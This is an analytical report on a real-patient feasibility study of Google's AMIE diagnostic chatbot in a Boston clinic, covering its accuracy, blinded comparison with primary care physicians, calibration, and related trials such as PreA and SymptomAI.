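Koshy and Rodman each compared AMIE's lists with the final diagnoses, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They used the Bond/Graber scale, which runs from 1 to 5. A list scores 5 if it contains the actual diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, and lower if it contains only more loosely related conditions or nothing relevant. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as hits, and for these the raters also noted how far down the list the diagnosis appeared.

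| Part of AMIE's list | Cases with the final diagnosis | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 55 of 98 | 56.1% | 46% to 66% |
| First three | 73 of 98 | 74.5% | 66% to 83% |
| First five | 83 of 98 | 84.7% | 78% to 92% |
| First seven | 88 of 98 | 89.8% | 84% to 96% |

The intervals come from the standard formula for a proportion p among n cases:

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

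They allow for the luck of which 98 patients took part, but not for errors in the final diagnoses.

The 90% accuracy in the preprint's abstract is for the first seven entries in AMIE's list of diagnoses. Entries eight to ten added no hits. Of the 88 hits, 80 were exact and eight were close, so counting only exact matches would lower the figure to 82%. Most of AMIE's ten misses were not wildly wrong. Eight scored 3, one scored 2 and one scored 1.

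A list of seven conditions can remind a doctor preparing for a visit what to rule out, but a long list can frighten a patient. According to Hits Radio, a doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious. Top-k accuracy doesn't penalize this, because adding a frightening but unlikely condition to the end of a list can raise the score but never lower it.

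AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for presumptive diagnoses than for test-confirmed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small, the statistical test could easily fail to detect a gap of ten percentage points. Even if all ten of AMIE's misses were among the test-confirmed cases, it still listed the diagnosis in 36 of 46, or 78%. If the misses were split about evenly between the two groups, it did so in 41 of 46, or 89%. AMIE's good result therefore doesn't depend on the cases in which the PCP's opinion was used as the correct diagnosis.

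Koshy and Rodman scored only AMIE's lists on this scale, so there is no matching accuracy figure for the PCPs. Scoring the PCPs' lists the same way would have been unfair to AMIE, because in 35 cases the correct answer came from the PCP's own judgment. The researchers compared AMIE and the PCPs in a different way.

### Preparing the lists and plans for a blinded comparison

Eight internists, the same co-authors who had rated AMIE's conversations, compared its diagnoses and plans with the PCPs'. None rated a case whose chat they had supervised. The PCPs were not all experienced physicians. Of the 100 patients who completed a chat, 26 were due to see a resident and 12 a nurse practitioner.

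The evaluators were not supposed to know whose work they were reading. AMIE writes long, orderly lists, while a doctor's note may be a few clipped phrases, so the team first made them look alike:

1. The three internists who had chosen the final diagnoses copied the PCP's diagnoses and plan from the medical record.
2. The team cut the longer list of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one. This was usually AMIE's.
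3. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the PCPs' and AMIE's plans in a common format, with instructions to make each "sound like it's coming from the chatbot".
4. Three evaluators rated each case in random order. They scored AMIE's and the PCP's work separately on five-point scales and then compared the two side by side. The researchers used the median of the three ratings.

Because AMIE's lists were shortened to match the length of the PCPs' lists, only its first choices were judged. If a PCP wrote down only "viral infection", the evaluators saw only AMIE's first entry, which matched the final diagnosis in 56% of all cases. The comparison may also have put the doctors at a disadvantage, because a PCP who considers pneumonia and dismisses it after listening to the chest may never write it down.

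The instructions for rewriting the plans were hard to follow exactly. Gemini had to give each plan two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps, each 10 to 20 words long, without adding or removing anything. If the PCP found the coughing woman's chest clear and ordered no tests, Gemini would have to invent two diagnostic steps or break the format. If AMIE proposed five tests, Gemini would have to fit them into two steps. Padding one plan and condensing the other would make them look more alike than they were, especially in how much testing they involved. The PCPs still scored higher on cost effectiveness, so the real gap may be wider than the ratings suggest.

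Brodeur and colleagues checked 270 rewritten outputs by hand and concluded that the rewriting preserved the meaning. Their detailed results cover 30 outputs from AMIE and 30 from PCPs. Reviewers found three clinically significant differences, one addition and two changes, all in AMIE's outputs. Gemini may therefore have significantly altered as many as one in ten of AMIE's outputs, which could have raised or lowered AMIE's ratings.

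### What the evaluators thought

In the side-by-side comparison, the evaluators judged the two lists of diagnoses equally good in 67 of the 98 cases. They preferred the PCP's list in 18 cases and AMIE's in 13. They judged the plans equally good in 47 cases, preferred the PCP's in 26 and preferred AMIE's in 25.

The separate ratings favored the PCPs more clearly. The table gives the number of cases out of 98 with a favorable rating (4 or 5) and, in brackets, the number with the top rating:

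| What the evaluators rated | AMIE | PCPs | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the list of diagnoses | 81 (59) | 90 (66) | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 81 (64) | 92 (74) | 0.1 |
| Cost effectiveness of the plan | 83 (66) | 95 (86) | 0.004 |
| Practicality of the plan | 92 (73) | 98 (91) | 0.003 |
| Safety of the plan | 91 (86) | 93 (87) | 1.0 |

The PCPs scored higher in every row, though only the differences in cost effectiveness and practicality were statistically significant. The evaluators rated four of AMIE's plans unfavorably for appropriateness, four for cost effectiveness, two for practicality and two for safety. They rated none of the PCPs' plans unfavorably on any of these measures.

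The two plans with poor safety ratings deserve attention despite the P value of 1.0. That P value describes the ratings as a whole, and most plans of both kinds were rated very safe, but a clinic would also want to know what was wrong with the worst ones. They put no patient at risk in this study, because neither patients nor PCPs saw AMIE's full plans. Using the median may also hide some problems, since a plan that two evaluators rated 5 for safety and the third rated 1 counted as a 5.

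Evaluators comparing the plans side by side preferred AMIE's about as often as the PCPs', but they gave AMIE's lower marks when rating the plans separately. They may have liked a thorough plan overall even when it included an unnecessary test. Yesil concluded from the peer-reviewed version that human doctors "still write better treatment plans". This conclusion has some support in the separate ratings but not in the side-by-side preferences. Yesil also suggested that peer review had softened earlier claims of AMIE's superiority. The preprint had already reported that the PCPs scored higher on cost and practicality, so that result didn't come from peer review.

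### Whether AMIE was as good as the doctors

The ratings of AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses and plans were similar in several respects, but "demonstrated" is too strong a word when Brodeur and colleagues write that they "demonstrated PCPs and AMIE had overall similar quality". As in the first test with actors, the researchers tested only for differences, and 98 patients are too few to rule one out.

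To show that AMIE is as good as a doctor, researchers would need a non-inferiority test. They would decide in advance how much worse AMIE could be and still count as good enough, then collect enough data to rule out anything worse. The analysis plan in the preprint describes no such test. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* calls AMIE's plans "non-inferior" to those of doctors, but that study used actors, so its result doesn't establish non-inferiority with real patients.

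In side-by-side comparisons, the evaluators preferred the PCP's plan in one more case than AMIE's, a lead of one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from 13 points in AMIE's favor to 15 points in the PCPs' favor. The evaluators also preferred the PCPs' lists of diagnoses, by five points, with an interval from 6 points in AMIE's favor to 16 points in the PCPs' favor. Both results are compatible with no difference or a fairly large one.

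A statistical correction further weakens the claim of similar quality. Because the researchers compared five ratings, they used the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each P value by five. This reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, but it also makes real differences easier to miss. If the published P value of 0.1 for appropriateness includes the correction, as the description of the analysis suggests, the original value was between 0.01 and 0.03. In a single comparison, that would count as evidence that the PCPs' plans were more appropriate.

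The PCPs could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the typed chat. Brodeur and colleagues argue that this explains AMIE's lower scores for cost and practicality. A PCP who hears clear lungs can skip the X-ray, but AMIE can't listen to the lungs, so it has to consider more diagnoses and suggest more tests. The researchers expect AMIE to improve with access to records and video.

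This explanation is plausible, and an earlier result gives it some support. In the simulated study of treatment over three visits, where the doctors couldn't examine anyone either, AMIE avoided inappropriate tests about as well as they did. But that study used an older version of AMIE, and the clinic study didn't test how AMIE performs with more information. The evaluators also judged practicality "given the context of our health system". Most of the evaluators worked at the same hospital as the PCPs, who knew which tests and appointments their clinic could easily arrange. Better instructions could probably give AMIE some of this information.

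Because the PCPs had information that AMIE lacked, the study is a poor test of whether AMIE reasons as well as a doctor who has the same facts. It is a fairer test of whether a text chat could replace the visit, since a chatbot working alone would also lack the examination. For that use, the PCPs' lead counts against AMIE, whatever the reason for it.

Because the PCPs could read the transcript, the study compared AMIE with doctors who often had its help rather than with doctors working as usual. Brodeur and colleagues count this as an advantage for the doctors, and it probably was one when AMIE's history contained something useful. But a PCP who adopted AMIE's diagnosis would also make the two lists more alike, which could account for some of the 67 ties. The study can't separate this effect from the advantage to the doctors.

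**Evaluators who recognized the source.** The evaluators could guess which work was AMIE's or decline to guess. Brodeur and colleagues report that they guessed in 84% of cases and that "making a guess and guessing correctly" happened in only 59%. That sounds close to the 50% that coin tosses would give, but the 59% is a share of all 98 cases, including those without a guess. It corresponds to 58 correct guesses. If the 84% also refers to all 98 cases, the evaluators made 82 guesses:

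share of guesses that were right = 58 ÷ 82 ≈ 71%

Random guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts. The blinding hid the source in many cases, but it was weaker than the preprint's word "robust" suggests.

The ratings could still have been fair. An evaluator might have recognized AMIE's plan because it proposed an unnecessary scan, in which case the plan deserved its low mark for cost effectiveness. But an evaluator who recognized AMIE could also have rated it more kindly or harshly because of their opinion of chatbots. Ratings from outside evaluators would have been more convincing than those from the study's co-authors.

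Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that a single-arm study with live supervision is poorly suited to comparing doctors with AI. But they argue that their comparison was fairer than the earlier ones in one respect, because the PCPs in Boston saw patients in person or by video, as they normally would, instead of having to type. That may be one reason AMIE's lead disappeared, although the patients, the model and the scoring had also changed.

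### AMIE's confidence and its accuracy

A chatbot that makes mistakes would be easier to use safely if its confidence were lower when it was likely to be wrong, because the clinic could send the uncertain cases to a doctor first. The researchers could use AMIE's private notes to examine how its confidence changed from message to message.

They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract AMIE's list of diagnoses at each point, along with the probability it gave to each one. They then looked at the probability of the first entry and at the entropy of the whole list, which measures how widely AMIE spread its probabilities:

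entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th diagnosis, and lower entropy means AMIE is more certain. If AMIE considers four causes of the woman's cough equally likely, the entropy is 2. If it gives 70% to a viral infection, 20% to pneumonia and 10% to asthma, the entropy is about 1.2.

The researchers split the chats into 55 "successful" ones, in which AMIE's first diagnosis was right, and 43 "unsuccessful" ones. AMIE still had the right diagnosis further down its list in 33 of the 43 unsuccessful chats.

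AMIE grew more confident during both successful and unsuccessful chats, and its uncertainty did not differ significantly between them. After the first exchange, its list of diagnoses was already much more accurate in the successful chats than in the unsuccessful ones, and it then improved further. In the unsuccessful chats, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, even though AMIE had gathered more information.

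Brodeur and colleagues compare this to premature closure, a common error in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis too early and stops looking for alternatives. They also cite research in which doctors' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Premature closure may have happened in some chats, but the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Some complaints are easy to identify from the first message, so AMIE would get them right both early and late. Others may need an examination or a blood test, and more questions would not settle them.

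The analysis is limited because the probabilities were AMIE's own estimates and the model that graded each intermediate list belongs to the same family as AMIE. The groups had 55 and 43 chats, so the researchers could also have missed a modest link between confidence and accuracy. For now, though, a high probability from AMIE is not a good reason for a clinic to skip checking a diagnosis.

Brodeur and colleagues go further and conclude that showing doctors AMIE's reasoning traces would be unlikely to improve their diagnoses. But they withheld the traces from the PCPs, mainly because the traces were too long to read before a visit, so the study didn't test whether reading them helps. A trace also contains more than a confidence level and can reveal faulty reasoning, as a referee of the simulated treatment study found when reading one.

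## What real patients showed that actors could not

AMIE did better than the doctors in most of its tests with actors but had no clear lead in Boston. Other things had changed besides the patients, as a comparison with two of the main simulated studies shows.

| | First text-chat test | Treatment over three visits | Boston clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Actor with a written scenario | Actor with a written scenario | Patient with an urgent care appointment |
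| Source of the right answer | The scenario's answer key | Reference answers and specialists' judgment | Three internists' reading of the medical record after eight weeks |
| How the doctors worked | By text chat | By text chat, with guidelines to search | In person or remotely, with the medical record and often AMIE's transcript |
| Version of AMIE | PaLM 2 with extra medical training | Gemini 1.5 Flash with extra medical training | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 2.5 Flash, without extra medical training |
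| Live safety supervision | None | None | A physician on every chat |
| Main measures | Accuracy of diagnoses, quality of conversations | Quality of plans at each visit | Safety stops, completed chats, experiences of patients and doctors |
| AMIE compared with the doctors | More accurate, with higher ratings | Higher ratings for plans | Similar overall, with lower ratings for cost and practicality |

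### What the scripts left out

An actor's script gives the reason for the patient's visit. The Boston researchers relied on the appointment record for that reason, and the record was wrong for the two patients who turned out during the chat to be ineligible.

Scenario writers know that patients hold things back, and some of the British exam scripts include a worry that the patient reveals only if the doctor asks. But a script can't show how often this happens at a particular clinic, or how often the real concern is one that the chatbot should not handle. The two cases may also be an undercount. Brodeur and colleagues report the mismatch for these patients because it made them ineligible. A patient who booked about a cough but mainly wanted to ask about a sore knee could have continued the chat and would not have appeared in these figures.

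Technical failures also matter more in a clinic, which can't replace a patient who has an appointment. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which a software fault stopped some chatbots from answering, and the researchers replaced the 98 people affected. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that device problems alone prevented roughly 7% of enrolled patients in Boston from finishing.

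Reading AMIE's output was an extra task for the PCPs in Boston before a visit, and some had no chance to do it. In the tests with actors, evaluators read the output because that was their job. A clinic therefore needs to know how often the history reaches the doctor in time, as well as how good it is.

Real patients also trusted AMIE less than actors had. Brodeur and colleagues describe the patients' ratings for confidentiality and honesty as consistently worse than in simulation. One likely reason is that actors talk about invented illnesses and lose nothing if the transcript leaks. A majority of patients still said they would be happy to talk to AMIE again. But these patients had volunteered, signed a consent form and met a physician on the call. People who come across a chatbot on a clinic's website might be warier.

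The patients' other ratings also tended to be lower than the actors' had been. Both the patients and the physicians who evaluated the chats answered four questions about empathy, understanding concerns, addressing them and looking after the patient's welfare. The physicians gave higher ratings than the patients did on all four. They were also more positive than the physicians who had judged an older version of AMIE in simulation.

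Patients seem to judge a conversation about their own health differently from actors, which is roughly how Brodeur and colleagues explain the ratings. If the Boston chats had simply been worse than the earlier ones, both sets of ratings would probably have fallen. The evidence is imperfect because the evaluating physicians were co-authors of the study and the earlier raters were different people. Still, neither actors nor physicians seem to be a good substitute for asking patients.

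### Why AMIE no longer led the doctors

Part of the change may come from how the researchers compared diagnoses. In the first test, they checked both sides' lists against the same answer key. In Boston, evaluators instead rated the quality of two shortened lists, and such ratings might miss a modest lead in accuracy.

The PCPs in Boston also didn't have to type, which probably helped them. But this may not fully explain the result, because AMIE kept its lead in the later video test, when doctors could talk to the actors. Those doctors still couldn't touch the patient or check a medical record.

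The PCPs' access to the record and an examination seems a stronger explanation. In the tests with actors, the doctors could not examine a real patient or search a long record, and *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports no domain in which they outperformed AMIE. The Boston doctors did better than AMIE on cost and practicality, where an examination or an old test result would be expected to help.

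### A comparison on equal information

Google's SymptomAI study offers a rough check, because the chatbot and the clinicians worked from the same conversations with people describing their own symptoms. Google Research randomly assigned 13,917 participants to one of five chatbots, all running on Gemini Flash 2.0. Two could ask any follow-up questions, and two used standard questions from medical school. The fifth had no special instructions and let the user lead the conversation.

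Two weeks later, participants reported any diagnosis they had since received from a healthcare provider. Panels of three clinicians read transcripts and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Each clinician then ranked the chatbot's list against those of the other two, without knowing which was which. The chatbot's list came first in 53.3% of rankings, compared with about a third if all three lists were equally good. The chatbot's top five also contained the reported diagnosis more often than the clinicians' did, and its lead was largest where clinicians felt least confident.

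A chatbot doesn't seem to lose its advantage over clinicians merely because the patients are real. In SymptomAI, ordinary people described their own complaints, and the chatbot still outperformed clinicians who had the same transcript. In Boston, the chatbot did not outperform the doctors, who had more information than it did.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. SymptomAI is a separate system from AMIE. The clinicians in the comparison couldn't ask their own questions, which Google Research lists as a limitation, and they might have learned different things if they had led the interviews. The "correct" diagnoses were participants' own reports of what a provider had told them, so people who never saw a provider had none to report.

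Google Research also looked at data from participants' Fitbits. In people whose top diagnosis from SymptomAI was a respiratory infection, measures such as skin temperature and sleep quality had shifted in the days before the chat. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's medical opinion. But it consists of group averages, and it can't show whether the chatbot correctly distinguished one infection from another in a particular patient.

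### Other changes between the studies

The cases also differed. The actors' scenarios were written to test diagnosis, and most described a definite disease. Many urgent care complaints are simpler and clear up without treatment. If AMIE and a PCP both write "viral infection" for a week-old cough, the evaluators have no reason to prefer either answer. Easy cases could therefore have produced many of the ties in Boston, even if AMIE or the PCPs would have done better on hard ones.

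The newer language model is unlikely to be why AMIE did worse. Judging by the earlier simulations, it should have helped, if anything.

The Boston PCPs may have been better than the doctors in the first two studies in the table. Those studies used physicians in Canada and India who met their patients only through a screen, and some of them may have done poor work. The Boston PCPs were treating patients of their own practice and were responsible for the outcome. But some were residents, so greater experience can't be the whole explanation.

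All of these changed at once, so the study can't show how much each contributed. AMIE's lack of a medical record and an examination probably best explains the doctors' advantage in cost and practicality, but this is a judgment based on the pattern of results. Researchers could test it by asking PCPs to write a diagnosis and plan after reading the transcript, after opening the medical record, and after examining the patient. If the doctors' advantage appeared only at the later steps, the extra information would be the likely cause. Giving AMIE the same record would also help test this explanation.

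### No estimate of benefit and no emergencies

The clinic study did not measure how much AMIE helped patients, because it had no comparison group that went to appointments without it. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomized trial of another chatbot, PreA, that did have a comparison group. PreA took histories before specialist visits at two centers in China. Among the 2,069 patients analyzed, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients used PreA by themselves and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of about 29%. Patients also rated communication with the doctor as easier with PreA, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44 without it.

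Even that result doesn't show whether patients were healthier. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot to save the doctor about 1.3 minutes. Doctors found PreA's reports more helpful than the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The Boston study has no equivalent figures to support the PCPs' impression that visits ran better.

AMIE's handling of emergencies also remains untested, because clinic staff had screened them out. Brodeur and colleagues note that AMIE "has been trained to suggest immediate action" such as a visit to the emergency room. This is weak reassurance, since the Boston version had no extra medical training and relied on its instructions and what the general model had learned in training.

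Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives reason for caution. It describes an independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers found that the tool may fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. AMIE might do better or worse, but the feasibility study can't show which, because triage staff had already judged its patients safe to wait.

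### People using a chatbot without a doctor

Nobody in Boston had to act on AMIE's advice alone. Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues tested a situation closer to that with 1,298 adults in the UK. The participants, who weren't ill, imagined themselves in a written scenario as the patient actors had, but they were untrained and had to decide for themselves what to do.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. In another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

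The same chatbots did far better without people:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| AI-simulated person using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right level of care about as often as those with a chatbot, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

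The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 of the opening messages left out information the chatbot needed. In seven of those cases, the person supplied more later. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

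Second, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell again, by about half, between the conversation and the person's final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people then listed, 39% were correct, so people could barely tell the correct suggestions from the wrong ones.

AMIE's design partly addresses the first problem, because AMIE leads the interview and asks for missing information. SymptomAI gives some support for this approach, since all four of its chatbots that asked questions were significantly more accurate than the one that let the user lead.

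The second problem would remain if AMIE worked alone. Its 90% score in Boston means that the correct diagnosis was somewhere in its first seven suggestions in 90% of cases. A PCP could choose between them, but a patient at home with a cough would have to decide whether she had a "viral infection" or "pneumonia". The researchers scored AMIE's lists, not what patients believed after reading them, so the 90% can't be compared with the figures for participants in Bean's experiment.

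That experiment tested three models from 2024, all now old. Rebecca Payne, a GP and co-author, said in Bangor University's announcement that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", which is a broader claim than the experiment can support. But better medical knowledge alone may not fix the problem, because the chatbots already named a relevant condition almost every time when they had the full facts. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but leave open whether people will get better results from them.

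The AI-simulated people did better than real people on average, and their results didn't show which scenarios real people would find hard. This should worry anyone who uses simulated people to prepare a medical chatbot. Their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to the human scores. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated people chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

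The simulated patients Google used to prepare AMIE work from detailed descriptions and may be more realistic than those in Bean and colleagues' fairly simple setup. But a good score with Google's simulated patients only justifies moving on to a test with people.

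## The next trials and the conditions for routine use

Google is running a larger test with real patients, this time with a comparison group. Schaekermann and Chen announced it on February 3, 2026, about five weeks before the Boston results came out. Google's partner is Included Health, which provides virtual and in-person care across the United States.

### The trial with Included Health

Google announced the trial while still waiting for an ethics board's approval. In June, Google wrote that it had launched the trial. In August, Palepu and Schaekermann described it as ongoing but gave no results or end date.

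| | Stated in the February announcement | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People from across the country who consent to take part | How many, with which complaints, and who can't join |
| System | An AI that draws on AMIE and two other Google projects | The language model, and whether patients see possible diagnoses |
| Comparison | Standard clinical practice | What standard practice includes |
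| Outcomes | The AI's capabilities and limitations in managing patient interactions | The main outcome, the definition of harm and the length of follow-up |
| Supervision | Nothing specific | Whether a clinician watches the chats or reviews them later |

The most important omission is which outcomes the trial will measure. A trial like this could measure how long visits take, how satisfied patients are, or how often someone with pneumonia goes home without treatment. The first two are much easier to measure but are poor evidence of safety. Schaekermann and Chen also gave no registration number, so readers can't yet compare the planned outcomes with the ones Google eventually reports, as they can for the Boston study.

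"Standard clinical practice" may already involve a chatbot. In June, Included Health (2026) described its own AI assistant, which answers routine health questions and passes riskier ones to clinicians. Half of the company's patients had access to it during a seven-week pilot. If the trial's comparison group can use it too, the trial will compare Google's system with care that includes another AI, so a small difference between the groups wouldn't mean that AI is useless.

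### A similar study of Fitbit users

The randomized study of medical AI registered on ClinicalTrials.gov as NCT07552311 is separate from the Included Health trial, though it also has participants across the United States. According to TrialX's *Generative AI Plan for Care Lab Study* (2026), its sponsor is Fitbit LLC, Google's maker of activity trackers, and participants must be Fitbit users with an Android phone. They describe their symptoms to a "Pre-visit Lab", which suggests possible causes, indicates how urgent the problem may be, and writes a summary to take to an appointment.

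It is almost certainly a different study from the Included Health trial. Syfrah's copy of the entry (2026) gives a start date of November 21, 2025, more than two months before Schaekermann and Chen wrote that the Included Health trial still needed approval. They also mentioned "Plan for Care" separately, as one of several Fitbit experiments. The entry lists a Google office in California as the only site and doesn't mention Included Health.

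The Fitbit researchers want to observe the output of "various generative AI models", so they are probably assigning people to different models rather than to AI or usual care. That design could show which model people get on with best, but not whether they are better off with a chatbot than without one.

### What randomization would settle

Randomly assigning patients to a chatbot or to usual care would show whether the chatbot itself makes a difference, which the Boston study couldn't. A trial might do this with several thousand people who have complaints like the woman's cough. If fewer people in the chatbot group later went to an emergency room with untreated pneumonia, and the difference was too large to be due to chance, the chatbot would be the likely reason.

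This works only if the researchers count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who never manage to log in. In Boston, 14 of the 114 patients who began a session didn't complete the chat. If a trial dropped such people from the chatbot group but kept similar people in the comparison group, the chatbot group would have a larger share of people who are good with computers than the comparison group.

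Even in a randomized trial, patients know whether they have talked to a chatbot, and that can influence their ratings. That knowledge is less likely to affect hospital admissions or blood test results.

The number of patients depends on how rare the outcome is. Suppose 1% of patients come to harm with usual care, and the researchers want to know whether a chatbot raises this to 2%. The usual approximation is:

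patients per arm ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 1% and 2%:

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300 patients per arm

The trial would need about 4,600 patients and could expect 23 harms in one arm and 46 in the other. With only 100 patients per arm, it could expect one harm and two, which nobody could tell from chance. The numbers change quickly with the harm rate:

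| Harm rates to tell apart | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |

A clinic may only want to know that a chatbot doesn't raise the rate of harm much. If the true harm rate is 1% with or without the chatbot, a non-inferiority trial with the same power needs about 1,550 patients per arm to rule out an increase of one percentage point. The chatbot arm alone would still need more than 15 times as many chats as the Boston patients completed.

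### A finished trial from China

The trial of PreA, the chatbot that took histories before specialist visits in China, is an example of such a study. Tao and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. In a detailed review, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the physician Sanjay Basu (2026) praised it as one of the more rigorous trials of its kind but found large gaps in what it measured.

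PreA runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Like AMIE in Boston, it relies on instructions and a surrounding program, with no extra medical training. It interviews the patient, suggests one to three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and proposes tests. The specialist gets a report before the visit. Tao and colleagues froze the system before they enrolled anyone, so all the results are for one version, whereas the Boston team changed AMIE's model halfway through.

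They randomly assigned 2,138 patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to have usual care. These were the three main outcomes for patients who used it alone:

| Outcome | PreA alone | Usual care | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes | Platform and hospital records |
| Care coordination, from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 | Specialists' ratings |
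| Ease of communication, from 1 to 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 | Patients' ratings |

Basu considers the consultation time the most solid result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The specialists' ratings are weaker evidence, because almost any real report would seem more useful than the control report, which gave only the patient's age and sex. Tao and colleagues reported a 113% gain in coordination. Basu objects that the percentage depends on an arbitrary starting point and prefers to call it a gain of about two points on a five-point scale.

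Shorter visits are not necessarily better, especially when visits already lasted under five minutes before PreA. PreA also moved part of the work from doctors to patients. Tao and colleagues didn't check diagnoses against a reliable standard or measure repeat visits, the time to a correct diagnosis, or harm.

The trial was also too small to detect a rise in uncommon harms. With about 690 patients per group, it had only about a one-in-three chance of telling a 1% harm rate from a 2% rate. Detecting the difference in consultation time would have taken only about 60 per group, by the version of the formula above for averages. Google's trial could also be too small to detect uncommon harms if its researchers base the sample size on visit length or satisfaction.

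To look for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot, Tao and colleagues had a computer program try to tell from doctors' notes whether the doctor had seen a PreA report. It did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect. Basu calls this reassuring but indirect, and would rather see a record of how often doctors adopted, changed or rejected PreA's diagnoses. PreA's reports clearly disagreed with the doctors' notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of the cases where the two could be compared, but many notes were missing. The Boston PCPs thought the chat had changed what they did in more than half of the visits for which they answered, so Google has good reason to collect such a record in its trial.

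Cost and practicality were a problem for AMIE's plans in Boston. Brodeur and colleagues want to improve both, and they note that what counts as practical may differ from place to place. Training on a clinic's own conversations could be one way to do this, but an earlier test of PreA points to a risk. Tao and colleagues trained a second version of PreA on conversations from local primary care and tested it on simulated patients. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest a needed test in 39%, apparently because it had picked up local doctors' habits. The main version, which they designed with patients, doctors and health workers from 11 provinces, did better. This suggests that a chatbot can learn a clinic's bad habits along with its useful ones, but Basu treats the finding as a hypothesis because it comes from a simulation.

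Basu also wants the result repeated elsewhere. Patients at the two Chinese hospitals often go straight to a specialist, whereas patients in many countries first need a referral from a primary care doctor. He asks that future trials measure diagnostic accuracy, unnecessary tests and referrals, and above all safety, with errors and omissions defined in advance.

### What other outside experts asked for

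In June 2026, *Nature* published the study of AMIE's treatment plans over three visits and a study of MIRA, an AI system that works inside a simulated hospital record. Seven researchers and doctors commented on the two papers in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*. Most wanted evidence from real patients before anyone uses such systems routinely. They commented almost four months before the *Lancet* paper came out, so they were not assessing it.

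Only Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield brought up the clinic study, noting that the clinic's doctors had written more practical and cheaper plans than AMIE. He complained that the new paper returned to simulation without addressing this. The criticism is partly unfair, because Google had posted the simulated study as a preprint before the Boston clinic saw its first participant. But the team could have mentioned the clinic results in the final version, and Xing is right that readers should weigh the two studies together.

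Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh pointed out that AMIE based its plans on clinical guidelines and that the scoring also rewarded following them. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre questioned whether following guidelines closely always helps patients who need a more flexible approach. A trial that assessed plans by their effect on patients' health, rather than by how closely they followed guidelines, would avoid this problem.

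### Records, phones and video

**Access to medical records.** Brodeur and colleagues expect that a closer connection to the hospital's record system would send transcripts to doctors automatically. They also want AMIE to read the record. It might then find that the woman with the cough started a blood pressure drug three weeks ago, even if she forgets to mention it. They expect this information to lead to more precise diagnoses and fewer needless tests.

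MIRA's results give some reason to doubt that access to records alone will solve the problem. According to Xing, it ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors did, even though it had hospital data to work from. Its cases came from emergency departments, where doctors test more freely, so its results are only roughly comparable to those of a primary care clinic. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist in Barcelona, saw MIRA's ability to order tests and prescribe drugs as its most important advance. A clinic could let AMIE read records for a year without ordering anything, check whether its plans improve, and only then consider letting it order tests or prescribe drugs.

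Brodeur and colleagues describe the need for a laptop or desktop computer as a frequent barrier, but they don't give a plan for removing it. Patients needed a computer because the chat was supervised through screen sharing, so letting them use phones would require another way to supervise it. Participants in the Fitbit study already use Android phones, which suggests that the chat itself doesn't prevent phone use.

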